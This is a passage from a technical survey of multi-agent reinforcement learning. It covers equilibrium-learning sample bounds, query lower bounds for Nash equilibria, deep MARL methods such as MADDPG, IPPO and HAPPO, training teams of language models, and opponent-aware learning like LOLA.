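In a Markov CCE, the distribution over joint actions depends only on the state and the step, so players don't have to keep track of an index. If the distribution can't depend on the step, finding a Markov CCE is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE without needing a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. It takes $H^{11}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. In the example this is $10^{18}$, the same number as trying every joint action, but only the joint-action method needs more episodes as players are added.

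Two groups independently improved on this. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $10^{11}$ in the example. A Markov policy therefore takes $HS$ times as many episodes to learn as V-learning's output. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method.

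In Wang and colleagues' version, the players work backwards from the last step of the episode. Once they have fixed their policies for the later steps, the value of each next state is also fixed, and a no-regret rule can find a CCE for the current step. The players have no policies yet for the steps before it, so they reach it by playing joint policies chosen at random from earlier rounds. They collect new data in every round because old data reflect what the other players used to do. Both groups call this policy replay. It stores past policies and uses them to generate new data, instead of storing the data as ordinary experience replay does.

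Policy replay also helps when there are too many states for a table, as in Cui and colleagues' example of Go, which has up to $3^{361}$ positions. V-learning runs a separate bandit rule for each state, and a rule learns nothing if its state is visited only once. In the papers by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, each agent instead estimates the value of its own actions, averaged over the others' play, as a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and action, so the bounds depend on $d$ and not on the number of states. Cui and colleagues' bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, while Wang and colleagues' grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ but is polynomial in the number of actions.

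*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) combines the two advantages. A month later, *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) still listed as an open question whether an algorithm can also avoid even logarithmic dependence on the number of states.

These results rest on the strong assumption that the weighted sums can represent the values of all the policies that come up during learning. In practice, nobody can check this for a neural network. Wang and colleagues warn that if the class of policies is too rich, the game becomes "essentially tabular" again.

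### Results from 2025 and 2026

With a simulator, the number of samples needed is nearly known. Chen and colleagues describe Q-FTRL, a 2022 algorithm that combines optimistic values with a no-regret rule and samples each player's actions from that player's current policy. It finds a CCE with $H^4S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ sampled transitions, and the lower bound is $H^4S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. These match for two-player zero-sum games but differ by a factor of ten for ten players with ten actions each. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is achievable, because V-learning's sample count already scales with the largest action count rather than the sum.

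Li and colleagues reduced the memory needed to learn two-player zero-sum games without a simulator. Their algorithm stores only about $SABH$ numbers, the size of one joint-action table, and outputs a Markov Nash equilibrium after $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Nash-VI has the same rate but stores $S$ times as much. For more players, the bound of Li and colleagues still contains the product of the action counts.

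The rate also applies only after a minimum amount of data, known as the burn-in. This is $SABH^{10}$ steps for Li and colleagues' algorithm and $S^3ABH^4$ for Nash-VI. With two players and the example's other numbers, these are $10^{14}$ and $10^{12}$ steps, so Nash-VI has the smaller burn-in. Li and colleagues' algorithm has the smaller burn-in when $S$ is above $H^3$. Go meets this condition, as Li and colleagues say, but with their figure of $2^{361}$ states, either formula gives a burn-in of more than $10^{108}$ steps.

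Other recent work asks for equilibria that survive errors in the model, for example when robots train in a simulator and then work in a real warehouse. A robust Markov game scores each policy by its worst result over all transition probabilities within some distance of the training ones. Shi and colleagues were the first to avoid the product of action counts here, but only for a new way of defining that set of probabilities. In November 2026, Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did so for the standard definition, with

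$$\frac{SAH^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

sampled transitions. Here $D$ is at most $H$, and smaller if every player allows for large errors. The older bound contains the product but grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For ten players with ten actions each and an allowed error of 0.1 in total variation distance, the new bound is lower when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.01, and the old one is lower below that.

### Nash equilibria with many players

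V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. With many players and unrestricted rewards, no algorithm can find one with a number of samples polynomial in the number of players, even in a game with one state, one step, two actions per player and no noise. Babichenko's *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proved this for equilibria in which every action a player uses has a payoff within a small constant of that player's best. Each query names a joint action and returns everyone's payoffs, and some $n$-player games need $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) reports that later work extended this bound to ordinary approximate Nash equilibria, while an approximate CCE takes only about $n$ queries.

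The proof constructs a game in which finding an equilibrium means finding the end of a path along the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube. The cube has $2^n$ corners, and the path can pass through exponentially many of them. An algorithm that can query only one corner at a time can do little except follow the path or guess. Babichenko uses an earlier construction to turn the path into a continuous function $f$, whose only fixed point (a point $x$ with $f(x) = x$) is at the path's end. One way to then turn $f$ into a game is to have $n$ players choose the coordinates of a point $x$ and $n$ others choose those of a point $y$. The first group gets the highest payoff by matching $y$, and the second by matching $f(x)$. In equilibrium $x$ is close to $y$ and $y$ is close to $f(x)$, so an algorithm that found the equilibrium would also have found the end of the path.

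The lower bound doesn't depend on computing power, unlike the PPAD results. It doesn't apply to a CCE because the players can sample their own joint play and check it against their own few alternatives, without learning most of the payoffs. Their record of play is usually correlated, though, and therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Babichenko notes that without randomness, an algorithm needs exponentially many queries even for a correlated equilibrium.

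The theorem gives no useful bound for small groups. For two actions per player, the bound is $2^{n/22170}$, which reaches two queries at 22,170 players. For 3,609 actions per player, it is $16 \cdot 2^{n/6}/n^4$, which exceeds one query at about 150 players and reaches two million at 300. Babichenko calls the constants poor and leaves improving them open. The hard games are also very irregular. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth showed that a polynomial number of queries is enough for games with a short description, although the computation may still be slow.

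Markov potential games are another exception. Song and colleagues let one player learn at a time while the others keep their policies fixed, so each learner faces an ordinary MDP. Learning a near-best response takes about $H^3SA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for player $i$. The player who can gain most then switches, which raises the potential by about $\varepsilon$ or more. If the potential can rise by at most $\Phi$ in total, there are at most about $\Phi/\varepsilon$ rounds, and the total is

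$$\frac{\Phi H^3 S \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes. Since $\Phi$ is at most $H$ times the number of players, ten players in the example need at most about $10^9$ episodes to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. To get there, they have to agree on whose turn it is to learn.

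## Training neural-network agents together

The convergence theorems and sample bounds assume a table of states or a known set of features, so they barely apply to agents that store their policies in neural networks. These agents still face an environment that changes as their partners learn, and most of what we know about how they handle this comes from experiments.

### Old experience

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Training only on the latest experience makes the network unstable, so the agent keeps a replay memory of past transitions and trains on random samples from it. When other agents are learning, those old transitions may come from an induced MDP that no longer exists.

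Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways for independent Q-learners to keep using their replay memories. The first is importance weighting. Agent $i$ stores each transition along with the probability that the others' policies gave to the actions they took. When the transition comes up for training later, the agent multiplies its squared error by

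$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}|s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}|s)}$$

Suppose player 2 in the matching game has gone from showing heads 90% of the time to 10%. Out of 100 stored rounds, the 90 with heads get a weight of 0.11 each and the 10 with tails get a weight of 9. The weighted memory is then 10% heads, which matches player 2's current play. But the ten tails rounds carry 90% of the weight, so the 100 old records are worth only about 12 fresh ones. With four partners who have all changed this much, it takes about 4,300 old records to match one fresh one.

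Foerster and colleagues therefore kept the weights between 0.01 and 2 in their experiments, which brings back some of the error. In the example, a cap of 2 would give the tails rounds 67% of the weight instead of 90%.

The second method adds a "fingerprint" to each observation. An agent would face fixed rules if it could see the other learners' parameters, but a neural network has too many of them to use as an input. Foerster and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to tell apart the policies that produced the data in its memory, and those lie along a single path, the history of training. Their fingerprint is therefore just two numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. Adding the episode number doesn't help a tabular learner, but a neural network can treat nearby iterations as similar.

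They tested both methods on StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only its surroundings, and the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. The exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Some agents had feed-forward networks, which use only the current observation, and others had recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the episode so far.

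Agents without a replay memory did worst. Plain replay beat them in every case, so training on outdated data was better than replaying none. The fingerprint greatly improved the feed-forward agents, while importance weighting helped them only slightly. Combining the two was no better than using the fingerprint alone. Recurrent agents gained less, and neither method helped them in the three-marine battles. A recurrent network can already estimate an episode's age, because early episodes contain many random moves. A linear model could predict the exploration rate from the network's internal state.

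Neither method slows the drift. Importance weighting discards most of the old data and needs the other agents' action probabilities, which are available in a simulator but not from a business rival. The fingerprint needs almost no extra computation, but it only identifies which stage of one training run a record comes from, so it doesn't help with a partner from a different run.

### A critic that sees every action

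If an agent records the joint action, its old transitions stay valid whatever its partners learn. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which applies this idea to neural networks. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. The actor takes only the agent's own observations as input. The critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ takes everyone's actions and $x$, which can be everyone's observations. The agents need only their actors after training, so they can act separately. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

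The critic learns from a replay memory by moving towards the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

where $Q_i'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and the next actions $a_j'$ come from slowly updated copies of the agents' policies. The actor then shifts its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Some of the drift remains. The target contains the partners' next actions, so the value the critic should predict changes as they learn. Less obviously, the actor improves its response to what its partners did in the past, because each update takes a joint action from memory and replaces only the actor's own part with its current choice. The memory in these experiments held a million transitions.

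Lowe and colleagues also argue that ordinary policy-gradient learning gets less reliable as the number of agents grows. Suppose that $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and everyone gets a reward of 1 only if they all choose 1. A policy-gradient learner scales each update by the reward it received, so it learns nothing unless all the agents choose 1, which has probability $2^{-N}$, or one in 1,024 for ten agents. The average update shrinks as $2^{-N}$ but its standard deviation only as about $2^{-N/2}$, so for ten agents the average is about 3% of the standard deviation. Their proposition describes a reward for any unanimous choice, which would make the true gradient zero at this starting point, but their proof uses the version given here.

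This difficulty is real, but it isn't non-stationarity, because no agent's policy changes in the example. It isn't clear that a centralised critic solves it. A perfect critic would give a value of 1 if everyone chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that puts the sampled joint action into that critic gets exactly the reward it just received, which is still zero 1,023 times out of 1,024. The centralised critic does remove noise from its own training, whereas a critic that saw only agent 1's action would have to learn from targets that jump between 0 and 1 for the same input.

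In the experiments, MADDPG did best where agents had to communicate. In one task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and has to tell a listener, who can move but doesn't know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target in the following share of episodes:

| Method | Reached the target |
|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% |
| DDPG, the single-agent method it extends | 32.0% |
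| DQN | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% |

With the single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. The climbing game has the same kind of problem. A speaker that names the right landmark gets a bad reward if the listener goes the wrong way, so it doesn't learn to send useful messages.

The gains were smaller when agents had to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. MADDPG agents collided 44% less often than DDPG agents in groups of three, but only 14% less often in groups of six, and the two methods kept agents at nearly the same distance from the landmarks. If the gradient argument fully explained MADDPG's advantage, that advantage should grow with the number of agents, but two group sizes with three random seeds each are weak evidence.

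MADDPG needs every agent's observations and actions during training, and each critic's input grows with the number of agents. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that few people still use MADDPG, because newer methods such as MAPPO often do better, but that centralised critics have become widely used.

### Independent agents that learn well anyway

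MAPPO comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy, and throws the batch away. Let $w$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average. PPO maximises the average of

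$$\min\left\{wA,\; \text{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right\}$$

where "clip" limits $w$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If a good action has a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding increases once it reaches 0.6.

In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs this method by itself and estimates values from its own observations. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tests IPPO on the benchmark known as SMAC, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the map. The paper reports that IPPO, with little tuning, did as well as or better than the leading joint learning methods. In theory, IPPO should do badly for the same reasons that independent Q-learning does.

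MAPPO is independent PPO with a critic that sees the global state during training. In 2022 Chao Yu and colleagues reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that both methods were competitive on four benchmarks, including SMAC and the card game Hanabi.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that IPPO may be robust to some forms of non-stationarity. One plausible reason is that PPO has no replay memory, so each batch reflects the other agents' current policies. Another is that clipping keeps each agent's policy from changing much at once, which makes the other agents' environments steadier. Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues advised keeping the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ below 0.2 and making fewer passes over each batch on hard tasks.

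The clipping explanation is reasonable, but the theory doesn't support it at realistic settings. If each action's probability changes by at most 20% of its value, the absolute changes in an agent's policy add up to at most 0.2, or 0.8 across four partners. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the general bound then allows a change of 40 in an agent's value, although no value can exceed 10. Clipping also only removes the incentive to move a probability further, so an update to a network's shared parameters can still push it past the 20% limit.

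Small steps slow the drift, but nobody has usefully bounded by how much. They also slow learning and require a fresh batch of data for every update. Another possible explanation for IPPO's success is that the benchmark was too easy.

### Conventions that break with a new partner

In 2023 Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that agents could win many of the StarCraft battles in the SMAC benchmark by carrying out a fixed sequence of moves. Their policies knew only the time step, whereas a good policy should depend on what the agent sees. The group built a second version, SMACv2, with random starting positions and information that only some teammates can see.

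Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) extended this point with a custom game in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict what the other three will choose. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the team's shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. They trained IPPO agents with recurrent and feed-forward networks, and "blind" versions that received no observations. They then replaced two of the trained agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions.

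| IPPO agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score after two were replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in training because the agents had settled on predictable patterns of action and didn't need to see. The agents that could see had learned similar patterns, and their actions depended very little on their observations or memory. When the partners changed, all the agents' scores roughly halved.

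These agents had in a sense solved the non-stationarity problem. Once every agent sticks to a pattern, each faces a stationary environment, and its policy is a good response to the others. But the policy is good only in the MDP that those particular partners induce. The convergence results in earlier sections have the same limitation, since an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a policy will do well with a partner from outside it.

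Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the fixed-cycle partners, whose cycles started at a random point in each episode. Recurrent agents learned to work out the cycle from what they saw, while feed-forward agents did worse and blind agents failed. Tessera and colleagues therefore blame the brittle conventions on the benchmarks rather than on the networks' abilities, and want tasks that can't be solved without observation and memory.

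How far this applies to other benchmarks varies:

- In Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, the agents used their observations. However, networks without memory did almost as well as recurrent ones.
- In MABrax, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, networks without memory beat recurrent ones, and blind agents earned respectable scores on some of the robots.
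- In a fast reimplementation of SMACv2, recurrent agents won by a large margin, so the redesign seems to have worked.

This is a position paper that tests one algorithm, and its most striking result comes from a game that makes conventions easy to form. Centralised critics and agents that share one network might behave differently. The paper still gives good reason to discount the older StarCraft results, because a high score there doesn't show that the agents learned to deal with each other.

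One partial remedy is to train against several versions of each of the other agents. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent several policies and picked one at random for each episode. In a game where an adversary tries to occupy a goal, adversaries trained this way held it for an average of 8.35 frames against single-policy agents, compared with 7.94 for single-policy adversaries. This gain of about 5% required training two or three times as many policies.

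### Updating in turn

Agents can also update their policies one at a time. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 if they choose different actions, and each currently chooses B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise. They differ 18% of the time. Given the other agent's current policy, choosing B would earn each agent 0.9 on average. If both update at once, they both move to choosing B 90% of the time, and they still differ only 18% of the time. If agent 1 updates first, agent 2 can take the new policy into account and choose A every time, and they differ 90% of the time.

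HATRPO and HAPPO, which Jakub Kuba and colleagues published in 2021, make this work for any number of agents with a shared reward. They rely on splitting up the joint advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better a joint action is than the team's average play.

Put the agents in any order. Let $Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the team's expected return if the first $m$ agents take these actions now and the rest follow their current policies. With no actions specified, this is just $V(s)$, and with all of them specified it is $Q(s,a)$. Define agent $m$'s advantage, given what the agents before it do, as

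$$A^m(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})$$

When we add these up over all the agents, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a)$$

In the example, the joint action (B, B) earns 0, compared with an average of 0.18. Agent 1's advantage for B is $0.9 - 0.18 = 0.72$. Agent 2's advantage for B, given that agent 1 plays B, is $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. These sum to $-0.18$, the correct joint advantage. Adding up each agent's expected gain from switching to B alone gives $+1.44$, which is far too high.

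The agents update one at a time. Agent $m$ looks for a new policy that makes its own term positive on average, with the earlier agents already following their new policies. It can always keep its old policy, which makes the average zero because averaging $Q^{1:m}$ over that policy gives $Q^{1:m-1}$. So no term has to be negative, and in a one-state game the team's expected reward can't fall.

With several states, the new policies also change how often play reaches each state. The advantages come from states that the old policies visited, so the guarantee holds only if the policies don't move too far. HATRPO limits the KL divergence between each agent's old and new policies, a measure of how far apart their action distributions are. If the KL divergence is $\delta$, the absolute changes in the action probabilities sum to at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, or 0.14 for $\delta = 0.01$. HAPPO uses PPO's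 clipping instead.

The method needs a shared reward, since there is no joint advantage to split when the agents have different rewards. It also requires the agents to update one at a time. Each agent's environment still changes, but only between its own updates and in a way the agent can account for.

### Teams of language models

Reinforcement learning for teams of language models is a young field. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, finds that nearly all of the relevant papers appeared within an 18-month window. The clearest public example Zhang found is from the Chinese company Moonshot, which trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents and reports up to 300 for the next version, K2.6. Academic experiments typically use teams of two to eight agents.

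In many of these teams, agents take turns writing messages in a shared conversation. The conversation so far is the state, so when one agent changes how it writes, the others face contexts they haven't seen. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how this affects agents that update in turn. To save money, developers often collect a batch of conversations at the start of each training stage and use it for every agent's update. The first agent then learns from fresh data, the second from data one update out of date, and the last of $n$ agents from data $n-1$ updates out of date. Replay memory also leaves agents learning from outdated data, but here the data become outdated within a single stage.

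If each update has a KL divergence of at most $\delta$, each earlier update adds an error of order $\sqrt{\delta}$ to every later one. With $n$ agents, these errors, one for each pair of agents, add up to order $\sqrt{\delta}\,n(n-1)/2$. TeamTR instead collects new conversations before every agent's update, which leaves a penalty of order $n\sqrt{\delta}$, and enforces the KL limit on each step.

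Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using teams of small Qwen3 models (1.7 billion parameters each) and the same total amount of data for each approach. The "gap" is the difference between the gains estimated from cached conversations and those estimated from fresh ones, summed over a training stage.

| Agents | Accuracy, cached data | Accuracy, TeamTR | Gap, cached data | Gap, TeamTR |
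|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 71.2% | 86.8% | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% | 1.02 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% | 1.89 | 0.15 |

With cached data, each extra agent made the team perform worse. The gap is close to 0.068 times the number of pairs of agents at every team size, as the theory predicts. The fit is unusually close for measurements from three random seeds, and I would like to see another group reproduce it.

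They also tested three 8-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, and removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full TeamTR | 88.1% |
| New conversations before every second update | 79.3% |
| Cached conversations | 71.1% |
| New conversations, but no KL limit | 68.3% |

Removing the limit on step size hurt performance more than removing the fresh data. This fits the idea that PPO works for groups of agents largely because it takes small steps. The fresh conversations added only about 11% to the number of tokens and 12% to the time per update.

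The formal guarantee is much weaker than the results. Each agent's update improves the team by at least its estimated gain, minus an estimation error and a penalty of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}\sqrt{\delta}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. With their limit of $\delta = 0.01$ and, say, $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is $12.7A_{\max}$. No update can gain more than $A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10A_{\max}$, so at these settings the theorem guarantees nothing. Xie and colleagues themselves describe the logged version of the bound as a training diagnostic and not a literal guarantee. The theorem also covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time, and the main comparisons are with cached data, not with agents that all update at once.

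Another experiment shows the same brittleness as the prediction game. Partway through training, Xie and colleagues replaced the weakest model in a team, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a much stronger 8-billion-parameter model. The team's AIME 2024 score immediately fell by 18%. When they first trained the larger model to imitate the smaller one on 500 sample conversations, the drop mostly disappeared, and the team ended up with a much higher score than after the direct swap.

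In *SAT*, a paper with the same lead author, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to use only one batch of conversations per stage. They correct for the earlier agents' updates with importance ratios, like those for replay memories, but cap them at 1. If an earlier agent now sends some kind of message three times as often, the ratio should be 3, so the cap gives that message too little weight. The method needs less data but introduces a bias, which their bound includes as an error term.

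The paper's headline result is that three Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each beat a single Qwen3 model with 32 billion, but I don't think its evidence supports this. The main table gives the small team 86.3% on AIME 2024, against 81.4% for the large model. In the text, however, 86.3% is the score of a team of Llama models, and the Qwen team scores 70.3%. The paper's experiments on upgrading the team also start from an average score that matches 70.3%. If 70.3% is right, the small team lost by about 11 points.

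The upgrade experiments are more informative. Replacing two of the three models with 8-billion-parameter versions raised the average score on three benchmarks from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as training the mixed team from scratch (66.5). Replacing one model with a larger Llama model lowered the average slightly, from 56.5 to 55.9. The paper's advertised guarantee that upgrades help applies to a lower bound on performance, which can rise while performance falls.

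### Anticipating the others' learning

All of these methods try to limit the damage that other learners do. An agent can also try to influence how the others learn, as the alternating player in the matching game did. In 2018 Jakob Foerster, who had also led the work on replay memories, and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness".

Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be two agents' expected returns, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of their policies. An ordinary policy-gradient learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction $\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$, as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and tries to improve its return after that step. To first order, that return is

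$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

The opponent's step depends on $\theta_1$, because what the opponent wants to do depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA direction:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\right)\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

The extra term combines how agent 1's parameters change the opponent's next step with how much that step matters to agent 1.

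LOLA stops the cycling in matching pennies. With $x$ and $y$ measuring how far each player leans towards heads, as before, ordinary gradient learners move at rates $y$ and $-x$. LOLA adds $-\eta x$ to the first rate and $-\eta y$ to the second. These terms pull both players towards the equilibrium, and with $\eta = 0.1$ each full turn cuts their distance from it nearly in half. If only one player uses LOLA, they still spiral in, but at half the rate.

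Foerster and his co-authors found that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player can remember the last round, two LOLA agents often learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates as long as the other player does. Independent gradient learners learned to defect. The results differ because an agent that makes its cooperation depend on the opponent's gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, and LOLA's extra term accounts for the benefit of doing so.

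LOLA looks one step ahead. Meta-MAPG, from Kim and colleagues' 2021 paper, looks along a whole sequence of updates. The agent chooses its starting parameters so that it does well after everyone, itself included, has learned for several rounds. Its gradient has three parts:

- the usual effect of its current policy on its return;
- the effect of its starting parameters on its own later policies;
- the effect of its starting parameters on the other agents' later policies, because they learn from what it does.

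The third part, the peer-learning term, is missing from the 2018 method of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, which therefore treats the other agents' learning as an external factor. Kim and colleagues tested their method, Meta-MAPG, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with partners that started out as cooperators or defectors, in rock-paper-scissors, and in a task where two agents jointly controlled a simulated running robot. It adapted better than both LOLA and the method without the peer-learning term.

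These methods exploit the drift in other agents' policies, but they need a lot of information to do so. LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and rewards, or estimates of them, and it assumes that the opponent is an ordinary gradient learner with a known step size. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Meta-MAPG has to simulate several rounds of everyone's learning to compute a single update to its starting point. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation for large networks, which is a serious obstacle to using these methods with language models.

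Wrong assumptions about the opponent can lower an agent's payoff even in a simple game. Suppose a LOLA agent plays matching pennies against an opponent that doesn't learn and shows heads 52.5% of the time, so that $y = 0.05$. The best response is always to show heads. But LOLA's update assumes the opponent will react, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the update $y - \eta x$ reaches zero at $x = 0.5$. The agent ends up showing heads only 75% of the time and earns half of what it could.
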